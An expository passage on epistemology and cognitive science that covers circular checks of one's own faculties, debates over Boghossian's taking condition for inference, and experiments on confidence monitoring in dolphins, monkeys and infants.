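A reasoner can discover that even a single faculty is unreliable by using it, if the faculty gives enough answers to compare. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that if people's vision were *randomly* unreliable, it would give them many inconsistent beliefs, and they would stop thinking it reliable. The same wall would look blue, then yellow, then absent. Comparing answers would not expose *systematically* unreliable vision, because its errors would be consistent, like the readings of a gauge stuck at "full".

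This helps explain why some circular checks seem better than others. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable just because he says so, but that a critical listener can use a rich body of testimony to judge the person who gave it. A witness who describes the weather, the street and the times of the trains has many chances to contradict himself. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on bootstrapping would be enough to answer the objection to reliabilism, so there is no need to forbid it altogether. One natural restriction is to count only checks that could have failed.

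*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability need not be worse than consulting it about anything else. If so, Roxanne's mistake may have come earlier, when she believed an unchecked gauge about the fuel. This is plausible for gauges, but everyone believes their eyes before checking them, so something must make it acceptable to trust eyes unchecked.

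### Bergmann's harmless circles

Bergmann holds that epistemic circularity is harmful to people who already doubt the source in question but may be harmless to others. A man who thinks his colour vision is faulty has an undermining defeater for his beliefs about colours. He can't regain his trust by looking at a tomato and noting that it is red, as it should be, because his doubt covers that belief too. Someone without this doubt can draw conclusions from the belief about the tomato.

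On this account, suspending judgment after thinking about the matter is also a defeater. So Bergmann's distinction doesn't help someone who has asked whether her senses are reliable and can't decide, though Alston thinks a track record could reassure her. Bergmann has a better answer for someone who asks the question but never stops trusting her senses. Following Reid, he thinks people can know by common sense that their faculties are reliable, without inferring it from anything.

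The difficulty is that Roxanne has no doubts about her gauge, though she has never found out whether it works. She should therefore be able to bootstrap without harm, yet she still seems to learn nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the appeal to common sense makes matters worse. If people can't establish a guru's reliability by checking some of his statements against others, they can hardly establish it by hearing him say that he is reliable. Common sense seems to be in the same position when we rely on it to support the reliability of all our faculties, including common sense itself. Bergmann can reply that common sense is reliable and the guru is not, but this answer has the same weakness as the track record, because it works if the source is reliable but doesn't help us find out whether it is.

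### Foley and the brain in a vat

Foley asks whether people's trust in their faculties would withstand their own most severe criticism. He does not try to show that the faculties are reliable. The test is what would happen if people reflected, so nobody can pass it just by not reflecting. A manager who thinks he is a good judge of character fails if he would be appalled when thinking back over the people he has hired.

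The standard also allows for degrees of trust. Foley (2001), in *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism*, says that people should trust a faculty in proportion to how confident they are of its reliability and how deep this confidence is. Confidence is deep, roughly, if reflection would not easily dislodge it. Most people would remain confident in perception and memory after reflecting, so by this standard it is rational for them to trust these faculties.

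Suppose a computer feeds a brain in a vat the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain seems to remember checking sight against touch, and everything it seems to see fits together. However severely it examines its trust in its senses, it finds nothing wrong. Its trust is rational by Foley's standard, although nearly everything it believes about its surroundings is false.

Foley can accept this, because he separates rational belief from knowledge. The brain is doing as well as anyone could in its position, and it would be harsh to call it irrational. But then passing the test is only weak evidence that one's faculties are reliable. The test also has trouble with more ordinary cases, such as a man who believes that his hunches never fail and explains every failure by saying that he must have misread the hunch. If he is convinced enough, he will survive his own criticism because he is a bad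 critic. Foley could say that even this man would give up his excuses if he reflected properly, but that depends on what "properly" means, and Foley wants the standard to be the man's own.

### Wright's unearned warrant

The British philosopher Crispin Wright agrees with the sceptic that a track record cannot supply the first warrant for taking the senses to be reliable, because nobody is justified in believing its entries unless they already have such a warrant. But he thinks people can have this warrant without evidence. Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, calls it *entitlement*. It differs from Burge's entitlement, which depends on reliability.

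According to Pedersen's *Entitlements, good and bad*, the basic idea is that some propositions underlie a whole class of inquiries, and people are warranted in trusting these propositions unless they have sufficient reason to think them false. For example, someone who sniffs milk to find out whether it is sour has to take for granted that her nose works. Wright draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a door is to turn, its hinges must stay put. A person who refused to take anything for granted would be unable to inquire into anything, so she would be no more rigorous than other people.

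Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows only that trust is *practically* rational. A nervous patient may sleep better if she believes that her operation will succeed, and so have a good practical reason to believe it, but her better sleep isn't evidence that it will. Similarly, people can't investigate anything without trusting their senses, but that doesn't make their senses more likely to be reliable. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several strategies for showing that entitlement makes acceptance epistemically rational and concludes that none succeeds.

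*Entitlement, value and rationality* (Pedersen 2009) considers the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternative whatever the facts are. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended inductive reasoning in a similar way, and *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) reassesses a form of entitlement based on his ideas. Suppose a person could use her senses to answer a hundred questions. The numbers below are invented.

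| | Senses reliable | Senses unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts them | 95 true beliefs, 5 false | 40 true beliefs, 60 false |
| She does not | No beliefs | No beliefs |

If only true beliefs count, trusting her senses is better whether or not they are reliable. But if each false belief cancels out a true one, trusting them scores 90 when they are reliable and −20 when they are not, while refusing to trust them always scores 0. Whether trust is a good bet then depends on how likely her senses are to be reliable, which is the question she hoped to avoid.

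Entitlement may also be too generous. Roxanne has no reason to think her gauge is faulty, and she can't learn the fuel level from it without assuming that it works. A defender of Wright could exclude the gauge by limiting entitlement to things people cannot check independently, since Roxanne could fill the tank and compare. This limit seems sensible, though it gives people warrant without evidence where a mistake would be hardest to detect.

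### Zagzebski on resolving the conflict

In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski argues that trusting one's faculties is both inescapable and rational. Her argument starts from what people do when their states of mind conflict. In one example, she believes she turned off the watering system, hears the sprinklers start, and gives up the belief without having to think about it. She takes this automatic repair as her first model of rationality, and says that being rational means doing better what people do naturally.

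Zagzebski says that people naturally want the truth and believe that they can get it. When they discover that they can't show without circularity that their faculties lead to truth, they feel *dissonance*, an uncomfortable sense of conflict. Trusting their faculties on reflection removes the dissonance, so she concludes that this trust is rational. By trust she means a combination of belief, feeling and conduct, so the argument is meant to justify believing that one's faculties are reliable as well as the habit of relying on them.

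Benton, in *Believing on Authority*, replies that it is normally considered less than rational to keep believing something after finding that one has no grounds for it, even if one can't help it. He also doubts that the dissonance needs resolving. David Hume found that a game of backgammon with friends drove away his sceptical thoughts. Distracting oneself from unpleasant thoughts is very natural, so Hume's method might also be rational by Zagzebski's definition, even though it avoided the conflict without settling it.

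Some natural ways of settling a conflict are clearly irrational. In their review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, Tomas Bogardus and Paige Massey mention people who see a fair coin land heads five times in a row and conclude that tails is now more likely, and people who talk themselves out of their doubts after an expensive purchase. Zagzebski requires people to resolve conflicts conscientiously, but Bogardus and Massey think careful people make these mistakes too. They also describe three friends who disagree about how to split a restaurant bill. Jones knows she is terrible at arithmetic but calmly sticks to her answer. Brown thinks all three are equally good at arithmetic, finds no fault in anyone's working, and can't decide what to believe. On Zagzebski's view, Jones is rational because she has resolved the conflict, and Brown is not, but the opposite verdict seems much more reasonable.

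Fricker argues in *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015) that epistemic rationality is distinct from the psychological mechanisms that remove dissonance, and that the two sometimes work against each other. A mother who finds stolen goods in her son's room could restore her peace of mind by deciding that a friend had left them there. If she faces the evidence, she may live with inner conflict for years. The relief that comes from trusting one's faculties is therefore not a reason to think that trust is well founded.

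In *Zagzebski on Rationality*, Pritchard and Ryan (2014) argue that Zagzebski's account is especially vulnerable to scepticism, which she dismisses as unnatural. They agree that nobody can live as a sceptic, but they regard scepticism as a paradox, a set of claims that are each plausible and cannot all be true. Ordinary people naturally ask for reasons and stop when they run out of time or patience. Someone who wanted the truth and had no such limits would keep asking and end up with the sceptic's problem. So if rationality is doing a better job of what people do naturally, it seems to lead to the problem it was supposed to dismiss. Zagzebski could answer that this person has not done a better job, because she has made her inner conflict worse. But that answer assumes that removing conflict is a mark of rationality, which Fricker denies.

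### What the fortune-teller could learn

Suppose the fortune-teller grew up in a village where everyone consults crystal balls. She has never doubted hers, her trust in it survives her most critical reflection, all her inquiries presuppose it, and she is at peace with herself. Bergmann can still say that her beliefs are unjustified if the ball is unreliable, but she can't find out whether it is by consulting it. The standards of Foley, Wright and Zagzebski seem to allow her to trust the ball, at least until she has a reason not to.

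But she also has eyes. If the ball shows rain on thirty days and she sees rain on only six of them, she has to trust at least one of the two less. It should be the ball, because what she sees matches what she feels, what she hears and what her neighbours tell her, while what the ball shows matches none of these. She did not earn her initial trust in her eyes, and no check could have given it to her if she had started by trusting nothing. But she can earn the right to keep that trust, or to hold it more firmly, by using her eyes where her other faculties could have shown them to be wrong.

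## Does drawing an inference require taking the premises to support the conclusion?

The fortune-teller who checks her crystal ball against the weather relies on inference as well as sight, because she has to draw a conclusion from what she sees. Inference may seem to require more of her than sight does. A toddler can see a ball without thinking about seeing, but someone who reasons that a shop must be shut because its lights are off seems to regard the dark windows as a reason to think so. This is a view about one step of reasoning, and she may have no opinion about her ability to infer in general. Still, if inferring always requires a view about the step being taken, nobody can infer with as little thought about what they are doing as the toddler has when she sees the ball.

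### Boghossian's condition

According to Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she does. He calls this the *taking condition*. He adapts it from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because one is aware that other truths justify it. Frege's wording seems to rule out bad reasoning, since nobody can be aware that her premises justify a conclusion when they don't. Boghossian therefore requires only that she take them to support it.

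In his main example, a man wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. He does this quickly and easily, but consciously. The condition distinguishes him from people in whom one belief merely causes another. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man believes that he sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped cause his belief about the stain, but he didn't infer the second from the first.

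The coffee example might fail to count as inference only because its causal route is indirect, so Boghossian adds a more direct case. Whenever a depressed man thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, and does so because of its content. Boghossian says that the man still isn't inferring, because he doesn't take his having fun to support the claim about suffering.

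The condition is not a complete account of inference because, as Boghossian admits, the taking must also cause the conclusion in the right way. A man has not inferred a conclusion if he takes his premises to support it, is so startled that he falls downstairs, and wakes up in hospital believing it.

Boghossian also thinks the condition explains why reasoning is something people do, with the aim of finding out what their beliefs support. On his view, it also explains why a mathematician would be upset to learn that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist might not mind. The two seem to take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition would also explain why no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, since without a proof they can't take the axioms to support it.

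Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes that a good theory of inference should explain why it would be very odd to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that they are." This resembles Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Hlobil thinks this requirement is better than the taking condition.

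### Carroll's regress

The simplest way to understand taking is as a belief that the premises support the conclusion. The problem with this view goes back to Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept the conclusion. The same exchange works for the man in the wet-streets example, who reasons by *modus ponens*, the pattern "if P then Q; P; so Q".

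Suppose the Tortoise accepts these two premises.

- (A) It rained last night.
- (B) If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept that the streets are wet, because he doesn't accept that A and B lead to this conclusion. Achilles also asks him to grant that they do.

- (C) If A and B are true, the streets are wet.

The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down with the other two premises. The Tortoise then asks why he must accept the conclusion if he accepts all three. Achilles says that it follows from them. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as well.

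- (D) If A, B and C are true, the streets are wet.

He then has four premises and needs a fifth, E. When Carroll's narrator returns months later, Achilles has written about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Everything the Tortoise grants is obviously true, and the conclusion follows from premises A and B alone. But he never draws it, because whenever he accepts that his premises support the conclusion, he adds that claim to them and then has to ask whether the longer list supports the conclusion.

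The same thing happens to a thinker who has to satisfy the taking condition with an extra premise. To infer from A and B that the streets are wet, she must take A and B to support that conclusion. If she does this by believing C, and C is one of her premises, she is now inferring from A, B and C. The condition then requires her to take those three to support the conclusion, which means believing a further premise, D, and so on. She would need infinitely many premises to infer that the streets are wet, so her taking can't be a further premise.

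A defender might say that the belief in C stays in the background. Boghossian replies that this helps only if we can already tell background beliefs from premises. The difference seems to be that a thinker bases her conclusion on her premises and not on her background beliefs, but a theory of inference was supposed to explain what it is to base a conclusion on something.

There is also a regress in how a reasoner comes to believe that her premises support her conclusion. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) consider a detective who takes the butler's fingerprints on a weapon to support the conclusion that the butler did it. Normally she would infer this connection from a general principle, such as that fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of who used it. But that inference would require her to take the principle to support the connection, and she would need to get that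 further belief from somewhere too.

### What a child would have to think

If taking is a belief about support, the condition also seems to exclude young children and animals from reasoning. Opponents bring the same charge of over-intellectualising against other demands for a view of one's sources. Boghossian raises it himself, using an example of two children playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, reasons that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of one belief justifying another.

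We could instead attribute to Luke the simpler belief that one claim follows from others. He would then need no concept of belief, but he would still need the concepts of a claim and of following from. Simpler still, he could believe a plain conditional about bicycles, trees and hedges, which requires no special concepts. But this conditional is just like Carroll's C, so the belief a child could most easily have also most obviously looks like another premise.

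In the later *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian is less worried about children. He says that they understand the word "so" early on, and conjectures that they acquire a general notion of one thing supporting another at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, though he says he doesn't know the empirical literature. Even if he is right, his conjecture leaves out younger children. A two-year-old who looks for her shoes by the door because they aren't under the bed also seems to be working something out.

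He accepts that the condition excludes animals and machines. He is interested in inference for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and he doubts that animals could have reasoned differently. He thinks that if a machine reasons badly, we can at best blame whoever designed, built or used it.

### Intuitions and rules

Perhaps taking is an *intuition* rather than a belief, meaning that something seems true when one thinks about it. It may seem to someone that there must be more whole numbers than even ones, even after she has learned that there aren't. Nobody needs a justification for how things seem to her, so the thinker doesn't need an earlier inference to support her intuition, and an intuition is not a premise belief. In 2012, however, Boghossian rejected this proposal because he couldn't see how an intuition that the premises support the conclusion could justify drawing it unless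 the thinker also reasoned from the intuition.

McHugh and Way add that an intuition about support still requires the concept of support, so appealing to intuitions doesn't help with Luke's case. It also doesn't explain why Hlobil's remark is odd, because it isn't odd to say that something seems true but isn't, as people do with the whole numbers.

Boghossian's preferred answer in 2012 was that people infer by following rules, such as modus ponens. Someone who has a policy of answering emails at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, which looks much like taking premises to support a conclusion. Rules also explain why a person who can reason about rain can reason in the same way about a subject she barely understands. If she hears that every space-time of a certain kind lacks a Cauchy surface, and that a particular space-time is of that kind, she can conclude that it lacks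 one without knowing what a Cauchy surface is.

But following a rule seems to require inference. The person with the email policy knows that she must answer any email at once, notices that one has arrived, and concludes that she must answer it. If following a rule always involves an inference, and every inference involves following a rule, nobody can start doing either. We could avoid this regress by saying that following the rule is just having a disposition to move from such premises to such conclusions. Boghossian objects that this leaves out the taking, because the depressive has a disposition too. He eventually treated rule-following as a basic notion that can't be analysed further.

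By 2018 he had become more optimistic. He now says that people get their most basic takings through intuition, and that a taking can guide a thinker without a further inference. For example, a tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and she doesn't have to reason from this intention to follow it during the rally. In quick inferences like the one about the rain, the taking is *tacit*, meaning that it guides the thinker without being in her mind at the time. Similarly, the steps for unlocking a phone still guide someone who no longer thinks about them.

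The tennis player shows that a general attitude can guide what someone does without serving as a premise. But the example also makes it harder to say why inference needs such an attitude. If the player can go from her intention to a backhand without reasoning, perhaps the man can go from the rain to the wet streets without an attitude that connects them. Boghossian answers that the man's thoughts would then be merely associated, like the depressive's. Boghossian's case for the attitude therefore depends on nothing else distinguishing inference from association.

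### Inference without taking

Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, agrees that unconscious mechanisms won't make the rule-following account work if inference has to meet the taking condition, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks the condition may well be coherent but can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily seem to get by inference.

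Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people can draw an inference without taking the premises to support the conclusion. The paper gives examples of people who don't know what they are responding to. In one, it strikes a woman queueing at a post office that the clerk is kind. She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling the parcels, but couldn't say what gave her the idea. In another, a man who normally eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky. He is responding partly to the salt and partly to having learned that someone he dislikes loves pepperoni. If he heard that this person now avoids it, he would be less sure that the pizza was yucky.

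Siegel regards both as inferences because how well-founded each conclusion is depends on what the person was responding to. A stranger's taste in food is a poor reason to call a pizza yucky, and too much salt is a better one. Boghossian could say that the man tacitly takes his enemy's tastes to count against the pizza. But Boghossian also holds that a reasoner can become aware of why she moves from one belief to another, and the man can't. Siegel argues that if we drop this requirement and keep the taking, the theory is either unstable or poorly motivated.

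Her test separates the man from the depressive, whose belief about suffering is no worse for having followed a thought about fun. It leaves open what makes a conclusion depend on a premise in this way. Kornblith's answer is flexibility. A frog will repeatedly swallow pellets of shot rolled in front of it as if they were flies. A piping plover, by contrast, fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because it combines what it sees with what it remembers. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of what they are about. The plover's behaviour is more flexible than the depressive's thinking, but flexibility comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much of it reasoning requires.

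McHugh and Way reject the condition without saying exactly what should replace it. They point out other ways to exclude the depressive. For example, he may not be trying to find anything out. They also reply to the argument from agency that if a thinker could draw a conclusion only after believing that doing so would help her reach the truth, she would first have to reason about what to do, and that reasoning would require a prior belief of the same kind.

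They still accept a weaker requirement, that it is irrational to draw a conclusion from premises if one believes they don't support it, or has considered whether they do and suspended judgment. This explains why Hlobil's remark is odd without implying that every thinker has a view about support. A child who has never considered whether one thing supports another can't violate this requirement. The pilot who may lack oxygen faces a very similar requirement.

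### Shea's feeling of reliability

All the theories so far treat inference as a transition accompanied either by no attitude or by a fairly sophisticated one. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes something in between, a feeling that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. He thinks that Kornblith's theory leaves out people's sense that a conclusion follows, and that Boghossian's tacit beliefs don't explain this sense, because the thinker notices it at the time.

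1. The thinker considers some premises, and this automatically triggers her disposition to draw a conclusion. She doesn't have to recognise the type of inference first.
2. The same process produces a feeling of high or low reliability. It probably depends a good deal on *fluency*, or how easily the conclusion comes to mind.
3. The feeling affects what she does next. If it is high, she is more likely to accept the conclusion and move on. If it is low, she is more likely to hesitate, look for more information, or think the matter through.
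4. Experience gradually adjusts the feeling for that type of inference. It falls if the inference leads to contradictions, to disappointed expectations or to puzzled looks from other people.

Someone who has never studied logic may readily reason, "If the boiler is broken, the house is cold. The house is cold, so the boiler is broken." After some logic exercises, and perhaps after finding the house cold because a window was open, she finds that this step feels less smooth. On Shea's account, this change doesn't require her to have a concept of truth or entailment. It can also happen with non-logical steps, such as moving from "it's a whale" to "it's a mammal."

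The feeling avoids Carroll's regress because the thinker doesn't use it as a premise. It affects how willing she is to follow the disposition, but doesn't trigger it. She doesn't have to assess the feeling either. Shea holds that it is in good standing if it tracks reliability well enough, just as Sosa's animal knowledge needs no further belief to support it.

Most of Shea's evidence concerns other mental processes. In a typical experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots, say whether most are moving left or right, and rate their confidence. Their ratings are a fairly good guide to their accuracy, and people who feel less confident are more willing to pay for further information. Similar feelings accompany memories. He also cites studies of children and animals, but notes that researchers haven't firmly established whether the animals' signals are feelings.

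The closest evidence comes from research on reasoning. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs ten cents, though it costs five. The more such an answer feels right, the less people think about it further. People also tend to feel surer of a conclusion when the inference to it is valid. But these studies measure confidence in the *conclusion*, which also depends on how familiar the conclusion is and whether other people would agree with it. Shea says that a separate feeling about the *step* is his hypothesis.

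There is some reason to think that feeling that a conclusion follows is different from feeling confident that it is true. Someone who hears that all metal things float and that an anvil is metal can feel that it follows that the anvil floats, and still feel sure that it doesn't. But the experiments might have a simpler explanation, which is that easy steps make people confident in their conclusions directly, without a feeling about the step. Researchers could decide between these explanations by asking people to rate the step and the conclusion separately.

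The depressive also causes some difficulty. There is a lot of suffering in the world whether or not he is having fun, so his habit never leads him to a false conclusion. Shea defines a step as reliable if its conclusion is likely to be correct when its premises are, and by that definition the depressive's step is extremely reliable. With practice it might come to feel reliable to him. Shea could answer that other people's reactions would keep this feeling weak, since he thinks they may be the most important influence on it. But a depressive who kept such thoughts to himself would get no reactions. Perhaps we should then say that he has learned to reason badly, because it would really seem to him that the suffering follows from his having fun.

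### A view of one's reliability or a substitute for one?

Shea argues that the feeling represents something and is correct, roughly, if the step that produced it is reliable. This gives some support to calling it a view of one's own reliability, and it concerns the thinker's own reasoning. But the view is very limited. The same feeling accompanies every step that seems equally good, so a person can't tell from the feeling alone which pattern of reasoning it favours or why. She can't use it as a premise, and she can't ask whether it is right unless she also has the concept of reliability.

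In this report's terms, the feeling is a form of confidence monitoring. It also resembles source assessment, because it changes with how well a type of inference has worked in the past. It isn't a reliability belief, and a young child who has the feeling relies on it just as a toddler relies on her eyes. So for a child, it seems better to call the feeling a substitute for a view of her own reliability. It makes her cautious where she has gone wrong before, as such a view would, although she has no opinion about her reasoning.

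An adult who has the concept of reliability can base a view on this feeling. She may judge that her argument is shaky because it feels shaky. She can also learn to distrust the feeling, as students do when they find that the most obvious answer in a multiple-choice test is often a trap. Shea thinks that the feeling also helps reflective people when they have no time to reflect. A person who decides that a habit of thought is faulty will probably fall back into it in the middle of a conversation, but if her decision has made the habit feel less reliable, she may hesitate.

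Boghossian doesn't think a feeling is enough. He considers a thinker to whom conclusions simply occur, perhaps with a feeling that they are right, and says that to be fully rational, she must set out the reasoning and check it. McHugh and Way reply that this is a claim about fully rational reasoning, whereas the taking condition is supposed to apply to all reasoning.

### What a system needs in order to infer

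These positions set very different requirements for a child, an animal or a machine.

| Position | What a system needs |
|---|---|
| Boghossian | The aim of finding out what its beliefs support, a state (perhaps tacit) that represents its premises as supporting its conclusion, and enough control over its reasoning to be responsible for it |
| Kornblith | Representations that interact because of their content, flexibly enough for it to learn from experience |
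| Siegel | Conclusions that are better or worse founded depending on the states to which it is responding |
| McHugh and Way | Something more than one belief causing another, but no view about support. If it does consider whether its premises support its conclusion, it is irrational to infer while denying this or suspending judgment |
| Shea | For conscious inferences that the thinker performs, a signal of how reliable the step is, which affects whether the thinker relies on it. He leaves open whether this is part of what makes the step an inference |

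Boghossian would say that a program that marks some of a company's invoices as probably fraudulent doesn't infer anything, however accurate it is, because nobody holds the program itself responsible. Suppose its designers attach a number to each of its rules, lower the number when an accountant corrects a result, and have the program request help when the number is low. The number would then do much of what Shea's feeling does, without the program needing any concept of fraud or evidence. But Shea's proposal is about transitions between conscious thoughts, so it would apply to the program only if the program had such thoughts.

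## Can children and animals tell when they are likely to be wrong?

A fielder runs to catch a baseball without calculating where it will land. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock attributes this kind of skill to *quick and inflexible modules*, automatic processes that are fast because they have assumptions about the world built into them. One assumption built into the fielder's module is that nothing will interfere with the ball, so if the ball is about to bounce off a telephone pole, he can't judge where it will land until he has seen the bounce. Pollock thinks people also make most everyday inferences about probability this way. They use slower, more flexible reasoning when no module applies or when they have a reason to overrule one. He thinks it quite possible that many moderately sophisticated animals have modules but no reasoning at all.

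A creature that relied on its faculties without any view of how reliable they are could do very well while they suited its surroundings, but it would act on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one. As Pollock points out, no system of thought can respond directly to how reliable its faculties are, but the creature could respond to something that tends to accompany error, such as a faint memory or a slow answer. This would be confidence monitoring, and it might take the form of a feeling like the one Shea describes for steps in reasoning. Psychologists have looked for confidence monitoring in animals and small children by giving them tests with a way to avoid answering.

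### The dolphin's third paddle

J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 1995. They tested a single bottlenose dolphin, which had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which let the dolphin skip a tone and get an easy one of 1,200 hertz instead. The dolphin rarely skipped the low tones, but skipped more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz.

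A signal of uncertainty could produce this result as follows.

1. The dolphin hears a tone of 2,085 hertz and can't tell whether it is 2,100 or lower.
2. The difficulty produces a signal, perhaps an unpleasant feeling.
3. The dolphin has learned that pressing the third paddle when it has this feeling leads to an easy tone and a reward.
4. It presses the third paddle.

But the dolphin could also have learned about the tones themselves.

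1. During training, the dolphin often makes mistakes on tones just below 2,100 hertz and gets no reward.
2. It comes to associate those tones with poor results on the left and right paddles, and with better results on the third.
3. It hears a tone of 2,085 hertz, which is in this range.
4. It presses the third paddle.

In the second case, the dolphin has sorted the tones into three groups instead of two, and it needs no signal about its own answers. If its hearing suddenly improved, it would keep skipping the same tones until it learned that it no longer needed to.

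*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes two further explanations. The first is that the dolphin wavered when the tones were hard, and may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself wavering. Similarly, *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock, 2019) explains that an animal sorting patterns into dense and sparse could opt out whenever its arm doesn't move quickly towards either key, which would mean it was using a cue from its body rather than monitoring its mind. The second explanation is that all three paddles were available at once, so the dolphin may have ended up at the third by default on hard trials, when neither the left nor the right paddle attracted it strongly.

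The explanation from wavering is less of a rival than the others, since an animal that opts out because it notices itself hesitating does have a signal that it is likely to be wrong. Hampton sets this explanation aside because he wants to know whether animals have private access to their own minds, and an onlooker with a stopwatch could use the same signal. But a creature that only needs to avoid mistakes can use the signal even if others can see it too.

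### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Changing the tones is the simplest way to test whether the dolphin has only learned which tones to avoid or is using a general signal of uncertainty. If it had to tell 3,100 hertz from anything between 2,200 and 3,099, a general signal would lead it to skip the hardest new tones at once, while a dolphin without one would first have to learn which new tones to avoid.

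Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a design that deals with most of the alternative explanations at once. A monkey saw a picture, then waited long enough that it would remember some pictures and forget others. It then chose whether to take a test that involved picking out the picture it had seen. The monkey got a favourite food if it answered correctly, and a less desirable food for certain if it declined the test. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they were forced to take, which would not happen if they declined at random.

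The monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they could not have learned which pictures to avoid. They also chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they could not yet have wavered over it or felt drawn to one of the answers. When Hampton showed them no picture before offering the choice, they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays. A monkey might still recognise from its posture or alertness whether it has been paying attention, but to explain the trials without a picture, this account must also assume that seeing a picture makes the monkey attentive. Hampton tentatively concluded that the monkeys were most likely inspecting their own memories.

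Other experiments rule out only some explanations. Smith and colleagues (1998) showed monkeys lists of four shapes. The monkeys declined more tests on the middle shapes, which they remembered worst. One of the two monkeys also often declined when the test shape had not been on the list, although he was usually right about those. In a study by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys answered first and then bet a large or small number of tokens on having been right. They bet more after correct answers on both perceptual and memory tests, but they also took longer over the answers they got wrong, so they may have based their bets on how long they took to answer. Foote and Crystal let rats decline a test on the length of sounds before it began. In a different kind of test, monkeys could bend down and look through tubes before choosing the one with food in it. They looked more often when they hadn't seen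 where the food went. The table gives Hampton's verdict on each study.

| Study | Learned response to the stimulus | Response to own hesitation | Default when no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and lists of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys betting tokens | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Rats and lengths of sound | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
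| Monkeys looking through tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys declining memory tests | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Later work extended the memory result. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* describes a test in which six monkeys had to remember which of four places held food. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) report that monkeys' use of the option carries over to new kinds of test. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown offers provisional evidence that monkeys may use a single private cue for both perception and memory.

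The evidence that animals can tell when they are likely to be wrong varies considerably by species. According to Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, it is comparatively strong for rats and weaker for pigeons and dogs, and brown capuchin monkeys are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave as if they can tell. He warns that some of these differences may reflect how much researchers have studied each species, or tests that suit some animals better than others.

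### Infants who ask for help

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted the monkeys' memory test for 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, covered both with a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, and then let the infant point to a box. On some trials the curtain was closed while she hid the toy, so the infant couldn't know where it was. The researchers taught half of the infants that they could turn to their parent for help instead of pointing. The others had no such option, and their parents did not respond if the infants turned to them.

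Infants who could ask for help chose the right box 66% of the time when they pointed, compared with 56% for infants who couldn't. They asked more often when they hadn't seen the object being hidden and after longer delays. They also did better than the other group on trials where they had seen it being hidden, by 69% to 57%, so their advantage didn't come only from asking for help on trials where they hadn't.

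These infants may have been more motivated because they could interact with a parent. Goupil and colleagues reply that a more motivated infant should give more right answers. Over all trials, the infants who could ask for help gave about as many right answers as the others and fewer wrong ones. But an infant who has forgotten where the toy is should still find it half the time by guessing. If she asks for help only when she has forgotten, she should give up about as many right answers as wrong ones. For example, if she would get 56 trials out of 100 right by always pointing, and she asks for help on 15 trials where she would have guessed, she loses seven or eight answers of each kind and is right on only about 57% of the rest. She would reach 66% only if all 15 requests replaced wrong answers. She might come close to this if many of her mistakes came from false memories that she felt unsure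 of. Otherwise, motivation or chance probably contributed to the difference between the groups.

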